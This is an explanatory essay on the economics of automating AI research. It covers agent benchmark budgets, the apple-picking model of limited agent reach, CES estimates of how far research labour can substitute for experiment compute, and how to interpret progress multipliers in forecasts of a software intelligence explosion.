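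Joel Becker, a researcher at METR, argues that many benchmarks understate agents' abilities because they give them too small a budget. His post *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher If You Let The AIs Use Adequate Labor* defines an adequate budget as one that lets an agent continue until it stops improving or has cost more than a person would. On RE-Bench, a benchmark METR built, scores kept rising as agents made more attempts, although METR's staff had expected them to level off. Scores within a single long attempt did tend to level off, but agents could see their scores on most of the tasks, so a simple program could run many short attempts and keep the best.

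Becker finds similar problems in other benchmarks. In PaperBench, where agents try to replicate machine-learning papers, people with PhDs scored about twice as high as the best agent but had four times as long. The unusual machine-learning problems in WeirdML might each take a person a few hours, at a cost of hundreds of dollars, while agents spend at most a few dollars per run. In PostTrainBench, agents get ten hours to improve a model, but several stop after two to four. Time limits can also distort comparisons between agents. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) extends the time limits on Terminal-Bench tasks up to 32-fold, and attributes most of a performance gap between two agent programs to the original limits.

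Becker's criticism is a good reason to distrust claims that people beat agents on a benchmark where the agents spent a hundredth as much. However, it concerns how well agents would do with a human-sized budget. They could do much better than their published scores and still gain less than people from each further dollar. In METR's NanoGPT runs, agents had budgets of thousands of dollars, and people still had the advantage at larger budgets. One commenter on Becker's post expects the return to repeated attempts to be logarithmic at best. Becker writes that METR doesn't know the limits of larger token budgets.

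### Why an agent's gains might run out

Cunningham and Shetty (2026) offer an explanation for this pattern in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*. They compare possible improvements in an algorithm to apples on a tree. A robot picks apples more cheaply than a person but can reach only the lower branches. It makes fast progress until those branches are bare, after which running it again or running a second robot adds almost nothing.

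Let h be the share of apples within the agent's reach, x_A and x_H the money spent on agents and people, and r_A and r_H the rates at which each finds apples. Then

share of apples left = h · e^(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A) + (1 − h) · e^(−r_H·x_H)

The first term covers the low apples, which both the agent and people can pick, and the second covers the high ones, which only people can reach. Suppose the agent can reach 30 per cent of the apples and searches ten times as fast per dollar as people do, so that r_A is 1 and r_H is 0.1 per thousand dollars.

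| Budget | Picked by the agent alone | Picked by people alone |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 19% | 10% |
| $3,000 | 29% | 26% |
| $10,000 | 30% | 63% |

The curves cross at about $3,400, which is the agent's expenditure horizon in this invented example. But the company should switch to people after spending $1,350 on the agent, because at that point it would get more apples by spending the next dollar on a person. If it has a budget of $10,000 and spends the rest on people, it picks 67 per cent of the apples, compared with 63 per cent if it hires only people.

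In the law of motion, AI systems that add to research labour keep raising the pace of progress for as long as they work. In the apple-picking model, each new generation of agents causes a one-time jump, after which progress returns to the human rate until a more capable generation arrives. If new models arrive often enough, these jumps could look like smooth progress. The jumps could even become self-sustaining if each generation finds improvements that extend the next one's reach far enough.

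Cunningham and Shetty support the model with cases in which agents found real but mostly shallow improvements. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, let an agent work on the training of a small language model for about two days. It tried around 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, mostly adjustments to existing settings. Together these cut the time needed to match GPT-2 by about 11 per cent. Human contributors to NanoGPT, by contrast, invented a training algorithm called Muon, which cut the training time by 21 per cent and which several developers of much larger models have since adopted. Cunningham and Shetty are less sure how far agents can reach. They estimate about a week of professional work in one passage and about a month in another, and call the second figure a very loose reading of the evidence.

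The model fits METR's NanoGPT results reasonably well, but this is not an independent test, because Cunningham and Shetty also worked on that study and based the expenditure horizon partly on the model. AISI's results fit less well. The model assumes that only a better agent can reach further, but agents solved about 8 per cent of AISI's hacking puzzles only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more, which suggests that extra compute can also extend a given agent's reach. The model also leaves out both shortages of compute for experiments and human discoveries that create new work for agents.

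### From one task to a laboratory

These results bear most directly on how a laboratory should use inference compute. They support the idea that extra chips can improve each AI researcher's work as well as run more copies, at least on tasks with a clear score. They give little support to a constant exponent. If a model solves 40 per cent of its tasks and ten times the tokens would add ten percentage points, the elasticity of its success rate is about 0.11. Once it solves 60 per cent, the same gain implies an elasticity of only about 0.07. The elasticity of AISI's cyber time horizon was far higher, at about 0.65, so the result depends heavily on the measure used. None of these figures is the elasticity of the pace of software progress, which would depend on how valuable the newly solved tasks are.

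A laboratory also has many problems to work on. When an agent stops making progress on one, the laboratory can move its chips to another, so its returns to inference compute may diminish more slowly overall than on any single task. How much more slowly depends on how many useful problems the agents can make progress on. If there are few, extra copies of the agents will soon run out of productive work, however cheap they are.

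Laboratories also combine people and agents, while AISI and METR tested agents on their own. METR expects a person who uses agents well to do better than either alone. For example, a person could suggest a new approach when an agent is stuck, and the agent could then work out the details. However, METR also cites an earlier trial in which AI assistance made people slower. Measuring the effect of combining people and agents requires evidence from people at work rather than benchmark scores.

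Most of these tasks need very little experiment compute. AISI's study varied only the number of tokens, so it does not measure the return to running larger or more numerous experiments. NanoGPT does involve experiments, but each training run takes less than two minutes, which let GPT-5.5 try about 650 variants. METR notes that testing a change to the training of a frontier model may take millions of dollars of compute. An agent that succeeds by trying hundreds of small changes would be much less useful there, unless it could learn enough from cheaper experiments.

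## Can more research labour make up for scarce experiment compute?

More research labour can partly make up for scarce experiment compute, but nobody knows how much. Careful planning can save compute, but researchers eventually have to test their ideas on chips. The main estimate from AI companies' own spending supports either answer, depending on whether one counts raw computing power or the number of experiments close in size to the largest training runs.

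### How a shortage of compute can cap progress

The formula L^a · E^b keeps the elasticity with respect to labour constant, so enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. A CES function drops that assumption:

pace = [w·E^ρ + (1 − w)·L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

E and L are experiment compute and labour as multiples of their present amounts, so both equal 1 today, and so does the pace. The weight w, which lies between 0 and 1, is the elasticity of the pace with respect to compute at today's amounts, and 1 − w is the elasticity with respect to labour. The parameter ρ sets how well one input can replace the other. The inputs are substitutes when ρ is above 0 and complements when it is below 0. At ρ = 0 the function becomes Cobb–Douglas.

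When ρ is below 0, labour alone can raise the pace only up to a ceiling. Suppose w = 0.5, ρ = −0.2 and experiment compute E stays at 1. L^(−0.2) falls to about 0.4 with 100 times the labour and to 0.1 with 100,000 times. With unlimited labour the term disappears, which leaves a pace of 0.5^(−5), or 32. Without more compute, progress could then be at most 32 times as fast as today, however many researchers there were and however fast or clever they were.

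| ρ | σ | Pace with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | No limit |

If labour increases tenfold, ρ makes little difference, since the pace of progress rises by a factor of 2.3 to 3.2 for any ρ between −0.5 and 0. If labour increases a thousandfold, the same range of ρ gives a factor of 4 to 32. Ordinary changes in a company's staff are therefore very weak evidence of what would happen after full automation.

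The ceiling is also sensitive to w. With ρ at −0.2, it is about 410 if w is 0.3 and only 6 if w is 0.7. The formula also sets the parallelisation penalty λ to 1. If λ is 0.5 instead, the pace rises with R^0.5, where R is the research effort given by the CES function, and the ceiling of 32 falls to 5.7.

### Why AI research might differ from manufacturing

Epoch AI has used this kind of ceiling to argue against a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster without new hardware. It cites an estimate that the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing is about 0.7, which corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. It concludes that an explosion would fizzle out before software had become ten times as efficient.

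Tom Davidson disputes this in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He reports that economic estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the ceiling between about 2 and 100, but he doubts that they apply to AI research. In the underlying data, the ratio of labour to capital typically varies by a factor of about two, whereas automation could multiply labour by thousands or millions. The data also reflect increases in the number of workers, while AI researchers could be faster and cleverer as well. In a survey of eight AI researchers that Davidson cites, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if all of a company's researchers were as good as its best instead of its median.

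Estimates over longer periods tend to find higher values of ρ. Davidson cites a possible explanation from the economist Chad Jones, who suggests that firms cannot do much with a sudden influx of workers at first but eventually reorganise production around them. This might take a factory years, but Davidson thinks fast AI researchers might need only days or weeks.

Davidson also points out that ways to use less compute, such as running smaller experiments, have no close parallel in a factory. AI researchers could optimise every part of the software that runs their experiments, or work on improvements that need few large experiments, such as scaffolding. A CES function with a low ρ describes a process that stalls if any essential input is scarce. Davidson thinks AI research may be more like a choice between several routes, where a company needs only one that makes good use of abundant labour.

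Davidson settles on a ρ between −0.2 and 0, based mainly on his intuition that a ceiling below 10 is implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible. He acknowledges that a sceptic who finds a ceiling of 5 believable can reasonably reject this range. He adds that values within the range give similar results until labour has grown by a factor of about 100,000. This seems overstated, because the table shows a threefold difference between ρ = −0.2 and ρ = 0 after only a thousandfold increase in labour.

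### Whether compute and labour are in balance today

Ryan Greenblatt objected that both Davidson and Epoch AI had chosen their starting point without justifying it. Setting E and L to 1, with w at 0.5, assumes that extra compute and extra labour are equally valuable at the present mix. He imagined a company with today's chips and a single employee, Bob, who is as able as a typical AI researcher but thinks ten times more slowly. If Bob started from the same assumption with a ρ of −0.4, he would conclude that billions of superintelligent colleagues could make progress only about six times as fast as he does alone. Real AI companies are already far more than six times as fast as Bob. The formula treats both inputs alike, so the same reasoning would lead a company whose only computer was a man with an abacus to conclude that modern chips would hardly help.

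Davidson replied that evidence supports the starting point. AI companies pay very high salaries for the best researchers, and those researchers keep asking for more compute, so neither input can be close to useless at the margin. The same argument doesn't apply to Bob's company, because Bob can't even use the chips he has. This is a fair defence of a w somewhere in the middle, but it doesn't establish that w is 0.5, and the ceiling changes a great deal between 0.3 and 0.7.

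The growth of compute since AlexNet is harder to reconcile with a low ρ, because labour has grown far less. Greenblatt estimates that compute has grown by a factor of about a hundred million, and labour by perhaps a thousand to ten thousand. If the two were in balance in 2012, labour has grown a thousandfold, and ρ is −0.4, then one per cent more compute would now speed up progress by only about 0.01 per cent. If the two are in balance today instead, extra researchers would have helped almost as little in 2012. Neither case fits the fact that the industry has kept finding uses for more of both.

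Davidson accepted this as evidence against a low ρ when the input is raw compute. He thought it much weaker if the scarce input is the number of "near-frontier experiments", which are experiments close enough in size to the largest training runs to show what would work in them. If one of these takes 1 per cent of the compute of a frontier training run, the number that a company can afford is

N = 100 · E / T

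A company with equal amounts of experiment and training compute can run a hundred experiments that each use 1% of its training compute. If both amounts grow a thousandfold, the number of these experiments, N, stays at a hundred because each one is a thousand times larger. Davidson guesses that over the past decade N has stayed level or fallen slightly, while labour has grown about a hundredfold. He counts that growth as only a tenfold increase, to allow for duplicated work and lower average quality. With ρ at −0.4 and N unchanged, a tenfold increase in labour would lower the elasticity with respect to labour from 0.5 to about 0.28. Researchers would notice the shortage of experiments but could still contribute, which he finds roughly realistic. This version also explains why companies spend so much on compute as chips become cheaper, since they have to buy more each year to keep N steady.

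Davidson's original essay used history to argue against the view that progress depends on near-frontier experiments. Training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world can run fewer of these experiments than before, but algorithmic progress has not slowed. However, growth in research labour may have hidden the effect of running fewer experiments. With ρ at −0.4, a tenfold increase in labour would keep research effort constant even if the number of these experiments fell by about two thirds. A reader also pointed out that the number may not have fallen within each company. A laboratory that spends a hundred times as much on each model can still put half of its training budget into 500 experiments, each a thousandth of the full size.

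The near-frontier version implies that very slow researchers, such as those at Greenblatt and Lifland's imaginary SlowCorp, would have no use for more chips if labour were their bottleneck. Davidson doubts this, because they could use the chips to run every experiment at full size or let a program search through possible model designs. He adds that evolution produced intelligence through an enormous number of trials with almost no thought. He considers this the best argument against the near-frontier version, though not a decisive one.

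Greenblatt suggested that one-sided limits could keep a low ceiling on labour without these problems. In this model, more compute always speeds up progress. Labour multiplies the pace that a given amount of compute allows, but only up to some maximum, because eventually nobody can design the experiments any better. Such a limit would explain how compute could have grown so much faster than labour without losing its value. It also implies that if a company kept expanding both inputs together, extra labour would eventually add nothing. Greenblatt finds that implication strange, while Davidson finds it believable because researchers may learn nothing about a frontier run from experiments a billionth its size. Neither expects the limit to matter before progress is ten times as fast as today.

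### What AI companies' budgets suggest

The growing ratio of compute to labour cannot settle the question alone, because the price of compute has also fallen. A company would buy more compute per researcher as chips became cheaper unless the two were perfect complements. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, therefore compare the change in the ratio with the change in relative prices. If companies choose the cheapest mix of inputs for a given research effort, the CES function implies that

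ln(E/L) = σ · ln(wage / price of compute) + constant

Suppose wages double relative to the price of compute. If a company responds by using four times as much compute per researcher, σ is 2. If it keeps compute per researcher the same, σ is 0.

Whitfill and Wu collected data on OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Each of their 27 observations covers one company in one year, and they compared each company with itself over time. They assumed that AI systems contributed no research labour before 2025. Their first specification uses raw compute and gives a σ of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. This would make compute and labour strong substitutes, with no ceiling on the gain from adding labour.

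The second specification replaces E with the number of near-frontier experiments, defined as E/T multiplied by a constant for how much researchers can learn from smaller runs. This adds training compute to the equation, and the estimate of σ falls to −0.10 (standard error 0.18). A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra labour cannot replace missing experiments at all.

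The two results diverge because a unit of compute became cheaper while a near-frontier experiment became more expensive. In the CES model, a company's spending on research compute divided by its spending on staff is proportional to

(price of compute / wage)^(1 − σ)

The same spending data can imply different values of σ, depending on whether the input is raw compute or near-frontier experiments. Suppose that wages stay constant, the price of compute falls to a tenth, and the largest training run grows a hundredfold, so each near-frontier experiment costs ten times as much. Suppose also that the company triples its spending on research compute relative to staff. If the input is raw compute, it has become cheaper while its share of the budget has grown, which implies a σ of about 1.5. If the input is near-frontier experiments, it has become more expensive, and the same growth in its share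 implies a σ of about 0.5.

The gap between the two specifications persists in most of Whitfill and Wu's checks. With data only from DeepMind, which has the best wage data, they get 2.30 in the first specification and −0.01 in the second. With data only from 2020 onwards, they get 1.49 and −0.77, although 1.49 is less than one standard error above 1. When they use local wages to isolate changes in labour costs, they get 2.77 and 0.13.

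Whitfill and Wu do not choose between the two specifications. They have better data for raw compute, but adding training compute to the equation changed the estimate, which should not have happened if that specification were correct. In an earlier version, they leaned towards the near-frontier experiments specification for this reason, but cautioned that adding training compute could make the estimate worse if both specifications are wrong. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive and note that it is unclear whether the need for experiment compute grows with training compute.

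A weakness in the data particularly affects the near-frontier result. Whitfill and Wu had no data series for experiment compute, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. As they acknowledge, this makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant by assumption. It also means that experiment compute adds no information beyond training compute in the second equation. The estimate of σ there measures whether companies' headcounts changed with relative prices after accounting for training compute, which is a weak basis for concluding that labour cannot replace experiments.

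The other data have problems too. The headcounts include operations and product staff. OpenAI's accounts cover wages only for 2016 to 2018, so Whitfill and Wu filled in later years from job advertisements and salary websites, and assumed that salary made up 40 per cent of total pay. That share has probably changed, because AI companies pay staff largely in equity, which has become far more valuable. Compute prices come from public rental rates, but large companies get bulk discounts, and some get chips through partnerships with investors, as Anthropic does with Amazon. Estimates of training compute come from published models and seem much too low. By one reader's calculation, they imply that OpenAI's research compute in 2023 and 2024 cost about $30 million, but the company spent at least $1 billion in 2024 alone. An error of this kind would not bias σ if it stayed constant, but it would if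 it changed along with prices.

Companies may also not be choosing the cheapest mix of inputs. They might buy chips before they need them, or hire more slowly than they want to because new staff take time to train. Another reader guessed that doubling Anthropic's researchers would multiply its output by 1.5, while doubling its chips would multiply it by only 1.18. Those guesses imply that labour's elasticity is about 2.5 times that of compute, so under the Cobb–Douglas formula the company should spend 2.5 times as much on researchers as on research compute. According to the available figures, OpenAI spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute in 2024. If the guesses are roughly right for the industry, companies are far from the cheapest mix, which the method assumes they choose.

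### When better software makes experiments cheaper

Whitfill and Wu use σ to judge whether AI systems could set off a software intelligence explosion. In their model, better software lets a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, so labour grows with algorithmic efficiency, A, while experiment compute stays fixed. If σ is above 1, progress accelerates when λ exceeds the difficulty parameter, β. If σ is exactly 1, progress accelerates only when (1 − w)·λ exceeds β, which is a stricter condition. If σ is below 1, the fixed supply of compute eventually cancels the benefit of extra labour, and progress can accelerate only if β is negative. A negative β would mean that improvements become easier to find over time, and even a human staff of constant size could set off an explosion. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible, so in their model a σ below 1 more or less rules out an explosion.

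Davidson's essay contains an objection to the assumption that experiments stay fixed. When algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability with the same chips. Both inputs then grow in proportion to A. Doubling both doubles research effort whatever the value of σ, so the law of motion becomes

growth of A is proportional to A^(λ − β)

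and progress accelerates if λ is greater than β. With λ at 0.7 and β at 0.5, for example, every doubling of A would make the pace about 15 per cent faster, even if labour and experiments were strong complements.

In discussion of the earlier version, one of the two economists accepted that this changed the conclusion, although the paper keeps the original conditions. Complementarity would then matter mainly if software improved the two inputs at different rates. That is quite possible, since experiments consist largely of training runs, while AI researchers use inference compute, and a technique that reduces the compute needed to run a model doesn't necessarily reduce the compute needed to train it. If σ were below 1 and the efficiency of experiments improved too slowly to sustain its own acceleration, it would hold back overall progress.

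The objection is also weaker for near-frontier experiments. Better algorithms increase the effective compute of an experiment and of the frontier training run by the same factor, so the ratio between them doesn't change. A company could avoid this by holding its frontier models at a fixed capability for a while and using the efficiency gains to train them with less compute. It could then run more near-frontier experiments, but what it learned would have to carry over to larger models later.

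Counting better software as cheaper compute also lowers the estimate of σ. The effective price of experiments fell faster than the price of chips, so the companies appear to have responded less to each percentage change in price. Assuming A doubles every eight months, the estimate for raw compute drops from 2.58 to 0.89. Whitfill and Wu report the same figure in an appendix, as a check with adjusted compute prices, and describe it as qualitatively similar to the main result. However, an estimate below 1 would make research labour and compute mild complements, whereas the main result makes them substitutes.

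However, the calculation seems incomplete. Better software also increases the effective experiment compute that companies use, but the equation in the discussion adjusts only the price. Adjusting both would put σ at very roughly 1.5, if software and prices each changed at a steady rate. The raw-compute data are therefore still weak evidence that research labour and experiment compute are substitutes.

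### What AI researchers expected in 2024

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five researchers who worked, or had worked, at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked each researcher to imagine a company replacing every employee with 30 AI copies that had the same skills and worked 30 times as fast, giving it 900 times the labour. The company would have enough additional compute to run the copies, and its compute for experiments and training would keep growing as it had in recent years.

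The researchers said the main constraint was the time needed to run experiments. According to Forethought's summary, they estimated that progress would be 2 to 20 times as fast, but individual answers vary with the period the researchers considered.

| Researcher | Speed-up of one past project | Speed-up of AI progress overall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 times | 1.5 times for 3 years' worth of progress, 3 times for 30 years' worth |
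| 2 | 2 to 10 times | About 3 times |
| 3 | 8 to 11 times, possibly far more | 20 times |
| 4 | 10 times | 10 times for 3 years' worth, about 3 times for 10 years' worth |
| 5 | No estimate | 3 times for 3 years' worth, 5 to 10 times for 10 years' worth |

Much of the disagreement was about how far labour can make up for scarce compute. One researcher said that experiments would go 5 per cent faster if AI researchers ran them at smaller scales wherever possible, while another said ten times faster. Estimates of the gain from eliminating bugs ranged from 5 per cent to a factor of five. One researcher thought that good scientists already choose their experiments well, and that noise in the results limits how much better anyone could do. Another suspected that a few experiments account for most of the value, in which case better selection could help a lot.

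They expected small experiments to gain most, because writing the code often costs more than running it, whereas researchers usually debug large experiments at a smaller scale first. A company could also avoid the compute constraint, rather than ease it, by using its AI workers to improve prompts and scaffolding, produce specialised versions of a model, or write high-quality training data. One researcher thought fine-tuning was limited more by talent than by compute.

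The sample was only five people from the interviewers' professional networks, and Forethought thinks they represent researchers who expect fast progress. They also answered before AI agents did much of the work at AI companies. The estimates cover overall AI progress, so software progress alone would have to speed up by more.

Even taken at face value, the answers do little to narrow down ρ. With w at 0.5, 900 times the labour would make progress 2 times as fast if ρ were −1, 5 times at −0.4, 10 times at −0.2, and 17 times at −0.1. The five researchers' estimates cover nearly all of the range that Davidson and Epoch AI disagree about.

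## How does a progress multiplier change when compute rises?

Extra compute speeds up software progress, but it doesn't always raise the progress multiplier from AI researchers. If research labour and experiment compute are complements, more experiment compute raises the multiplier, because a lack of experiments limits the AI researchers less. If they are substitutes, more experiment compute lowers the multiplier. In the Cobb–Douglas case, which lies between the two, the multiplier stays the same. If a company also uses new chips to run more AI researchers, the multiplier rises in all three cases.

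### Converting one multiplier into another

A claim that AI makes a company "four times as productive" could refer to several quantities. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by Ryan Greenblatt, responds to such a claim and distinguishes two kinds of labour uplift. A *serial* uplift of 4 means that the AI systems are worth as much to the company as having all its employees work four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. A *parallel* uplift of 4 means that they are worth as much as having four times as many employees with similar skills and knowledge. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, uses the same distinction.

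Parallel uplift (the equivalent of more staff) helps less than the same amount of serial uplift (the equivalent of faster staff) because people working in parallel duplicate some work. Raising parallel uplift to the power p, the parallelisation penalty, converts it into serial uplift. The AI Futures Model, a detailed forecasting model of AI research, uses a p of 0.5, so serial uplift is the square root of parallel uplift. AI help equivalent to quadrupling the staff is therefore equivalent to doubling everyone's speed.

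In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimate the effect of the 900-fold increase in labour from the 2024 interviews, with 30 AI copies of each employee working 30 times as fast. With a p of 0.6 and an exponent of 0.5 on labour, having 30 times as many workers speeds up software progress 2.8 times and having them work 30 times as fast speeds it up 5.5 times, or about 15 times together.

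The share of tasks that AI does takes even more steps to convert into a progress multiplier. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), also by Kwa, assumes that AI systems do a fraction f of the tasks so quickly that these never cause delays, while people concentrate on the rest. This gives a parallel uplift of 1/(1 − f). If AI does 90 per cent of the tasks, the parallel uplift is 10, and the square-root rule gives a serial uplift of about 3.2. If the pace of progress rises with serial uplift to the power 0.55, the progress multiplier is about 1.9, so a company could truthfully report that AI does 90 per cent of its research tasks when its pace of software progress has less than doubled.

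Kwa's model has no serial step. It raises parallel labour to a single exponent of roughly 0.1 to 0.35 to get research output. This exponent accounts for both duplicated work and limited compute. The square-root rule followed by an exponent of 0.55 is equivalent to a single exponent of 0.275, which is within Kwa's range.

The exponent of 0.55 is Greenblatt's. His working formula makes the pace of software progress proportional to

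(serial labour uplift)^0.55 · (experiment compute)^0.45

He intends it for increases of less than about thirtyfold. The exponents add up to 1 because he assumes that making both the staff and the experiments X times faster would make progress X times faster. Buying more chips differs slightly from making experiments faster, but he doubts the difference matters much in practice.

The formula also gives the compute-equivalent multiplier, which is the factor by which compute would have to grow to match the gain from AI help. For a serial uplift of U, it is U^(0.55/0.45). Greenblatt also finds exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible, in either order, and the multiplier differs greatly between these choices.

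| Exponent on labour | Exponent on compute | Progress multiplier at a serial uplift of 4 | Compute-equivalent multiplier at a serial uplift of 4 | Serial uplift that would double overall AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 21 |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 2.1 | 5.4 | 5.3 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 2.6 | 25 | 3.7 |

The compute-equivalent multiplier varies most because it depends on the ratio of the exponents. It is useful to a company choosing between AI tools and chips, but a forecaster would need to know the exponents unusually well to rely on it.

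The last column uses Greenblatt's estimate that two thirds of AI progress comes from software and the rest from larger training runs. Kwa applies the same formula and finds that an uplift of about 3.5 would double the pace of research and development. Greenblatt's figure is 5.3. They agree about the value of AI labour, but Greenblatt's figure is for doubling the pace of all AI progress, including the third from larger training runs, which faster research doesn't change.

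### A tenfold increase in compute

Suppose that a company's human staff supplies 1 unit of labour and its AI systems supply 9, for a total of 10. Experiment compute is 1, w is 0.5, ρ is −0.2 and there is no parallelisation penalty. (The inputs are invented, and the results below come from putting them into the CES function, not from any published estimate.) The staff alone would have a pace of 1. With AI help, the pace is

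[0.5 + 0.5 · 10^(−0.2)]^(−5) = 2.8

so the progress multiplier is 2.8.

The company now gets ten times the experiment compute but keeps the same AI labour. Labour and compute are both 10, so the pace is 10. Without AI, the human staff would also benefit from the extra experiments and would reach a pace of 2.8. The progress multiplier is therefore 10 divided by 2.8, or 3.6.

If the company also runs ten times as many AI researchers, they supply 90 units of labour, which brings the total to 91. The pace rises to about 27 and the multiplier to about 9.6. With compute fixed at its original level, this CES function limits the multiplier to 32, even with unlimited labour. Ten times the compute raises that limit to about 115.

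The compute-equivalent multiplier rises much faster. It starts at 10, because ten times the compute would have helped the staff as much as the AI systems do. After compute rises tenfold with AI labour fixed, it is about 81. The staff can already run ten times as many experiments as before and struggle to make good use of more, so replacing the AI systems with extra compute would take far more chips. If AI labour also grows tenfold, the multiplier is about 1.5 million.

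That last number mostly reflects a limit in the formula. The ceiling of 32 also applies to a staff of fixed size, however many chips it has. Once AI help takes the company past that pace, no amount of compute can match it, so the compute-equivalent multiplier has no finite value. Greenblatt used the example of the man with an abacus to object to this cap, and readers who accept his objection have reason not to take a huge compute-equivalent multiplier literally.

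In the Cobb–Douglas case, ρ is 0 and the pace is E^0.5 · L^0.5. Extra experiment compute multiplies the pace by the same factor with and without AI, so the progress multiplier stays at 10^0.5, or about 3.2, and the compute-equivalent multiplier stays at 10. Other values of ρ give the following progress multipliers.

| ρ | Before the increase | Ten times the experiment compute, same AI labour | Ten times the experiment compute and AI labour |
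|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8 | 5.5 | 9.9 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.1 | 9.7 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 9.6 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 9.5 |
| 0.5 | 4.3 | 2.3 | 9.3 |

A company that adds only experiment compute could in principle learn something about ρ by watching whether AI help becomes more or less valuable. If it also expanded AI labour at the same rate, as companies are likely to do, it would learn almost nothing, because the multipliers in the last column are nearly the same. That agreement depends on the numbers chosen, and with much more AI labour the multipliers would differ again, because the multiplier can never exceed 11 at a ρ of −1 but has no limit at a ρ of 0.

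Kwa assumes Cobb–Douglas in his forecasting model partly for this reason. He expects the ratio of effective labour to compute to change by a factor of only 10 to 100 over the period he models, which is too little for a slightly negative ρ to affect the results much. He also doesn't find it absurd that unlimited compute would allow unlimited progress, the implication that led AI Futures to choose complements. He suggests that developers with infinite compute might reach superintelligence within days or weeks.

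### Choosing the baseline

In the worked example, the company ends up moving about 27 times as fast as its staff originally did, but its progress multiplier is 9.6. This is because the multiplier compares the company with a human staff that has the same new chips, and that staff would be 2.8 times as fast as before.

In a more realistic example from Kwa, compute grows eightfold over two years while serial uplift reaches 3.5. By Greenblatt's formula, AI help doubles the pace of research, and the extra compute multiplies it by another 2.5. Kwa concludes that research would be 5.1 times as fast, even though the progress multiplier was only 2. Company safety policies that respond to a doubling of progress attributable to AI therefore do not account for any acceleration that comes from compute.

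The figure of 5.1 probably overstates the acceleration an observer would see, because it measures the growth in research effort but not the growing difficulty of finding improvements. According to Kwa, compute triples every year, which by itself raises research effort about 1.6-fold a year. In the law of motion, research effort must grow somewhat just to keep the pace of progress steady. The two figures still differ, and a company that reports only its multiplier leaves out that difference.

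"At the same compute" is also ambiguous when AI researchers run on chips that could run experiments instead, because it could mean the same experiment compute or the same total research compute. Suppose a company spends a third of its research compute on running AI researchers. Without them, it could give those chips to its human staff, who would then have 1.5 times as much experiment compute. By Greenblatt's formula, that would make the human staff 1.2 times as fast. A progress multiplier of 2 with experiment compute held fixed would therefore be only about 1.7 with total compute held fixed. Holding total compute fixed better describes what the company gains from running AI researchers on its chips. The multiplier with experiment compute held fixed is easier to estimate from a survey of researchers, since they see only their own experiment budgets.

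Forecasts often use recent history as the baseline instead. Davidson and Houlden compare software progress after full automation with its pace from 2020 to 2024, but express the results in years of overall AI progress. They attribute half of overall progress to software, so by three years of progress in one year they mean six years' worth of software progress. A reader who took this as a progress multiplier of 3 would be off by a factor of two, even before accounting for compute.

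Historical baselines also become less reliable as AI takes over more of the work. The AI Futures Project, which develops the AI Futures Model, used to assume that the present pace of progress matched that of a purely human research effort. It dropped this assumption in August 2026 because it thinks AI systems now speed up progress noticeably. The old method attributed today's capability gains to slower, human-only growth in effective compute. It then applied that relationship to faster, AI-assisted growth, which would have made the model predict future milestones too early.

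### How a one-off increase fades

These multipliers describe the pace just after compute rises. In the law of motion, a one-off c-fold rise in research effort multiplies the pace by c^λ at first, and the pace returns to its old value once A has grown by a factor of c^(λ/β).

For example, suppose A is doubling every year and research effort then rises tenfold. If λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5, the pace jumps to 5 times its old value. The table shows the pace over five years, compared with the pace at a company whose effort stayed the same.

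| Years after the increase | Pace after a tenfold increase | Pace with no increase | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 0.85 | 3.1 |
| 1 | 1.8 | 0.74 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 0.59 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.37 | 1.4 |

The first company's pace returns to its old value after 2.3 years, when its A has grown 25-fold. By then the other company's A has grown only 3.2-fold and its pace has fallen to 0.56, so the first company is still moving 1.8 times as fast. The first company is well ahead and its lead in software level is still growing, but comparing its pace only with its own past would suggest that the benefit had disappeared.

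The example holds labour fixed. If AI systems do the research, better software makes them more productive, and research effort keeps rising without new chips. Davidson and Houlden summarise this feedback with a number r. In the notation of the law of motion, and with Cobb–Douglas,

r = (1 − w) · λ / β

If r is below 1, the pace still returns to its old value, but A first grows by a factor of c^(λ/β) raised to the power 1/(1 − r). With w at 0.5 in the example above, r is 0.7, so A would grow about 46,000-fold before the pace returned to its old value, which would take 7.7 years instead of 2.3. If r is above 1, the pace keeps increasing until software approaches some limit. Whitfill and Wu give the same condition for accelerating progress when σ is exactly 1.

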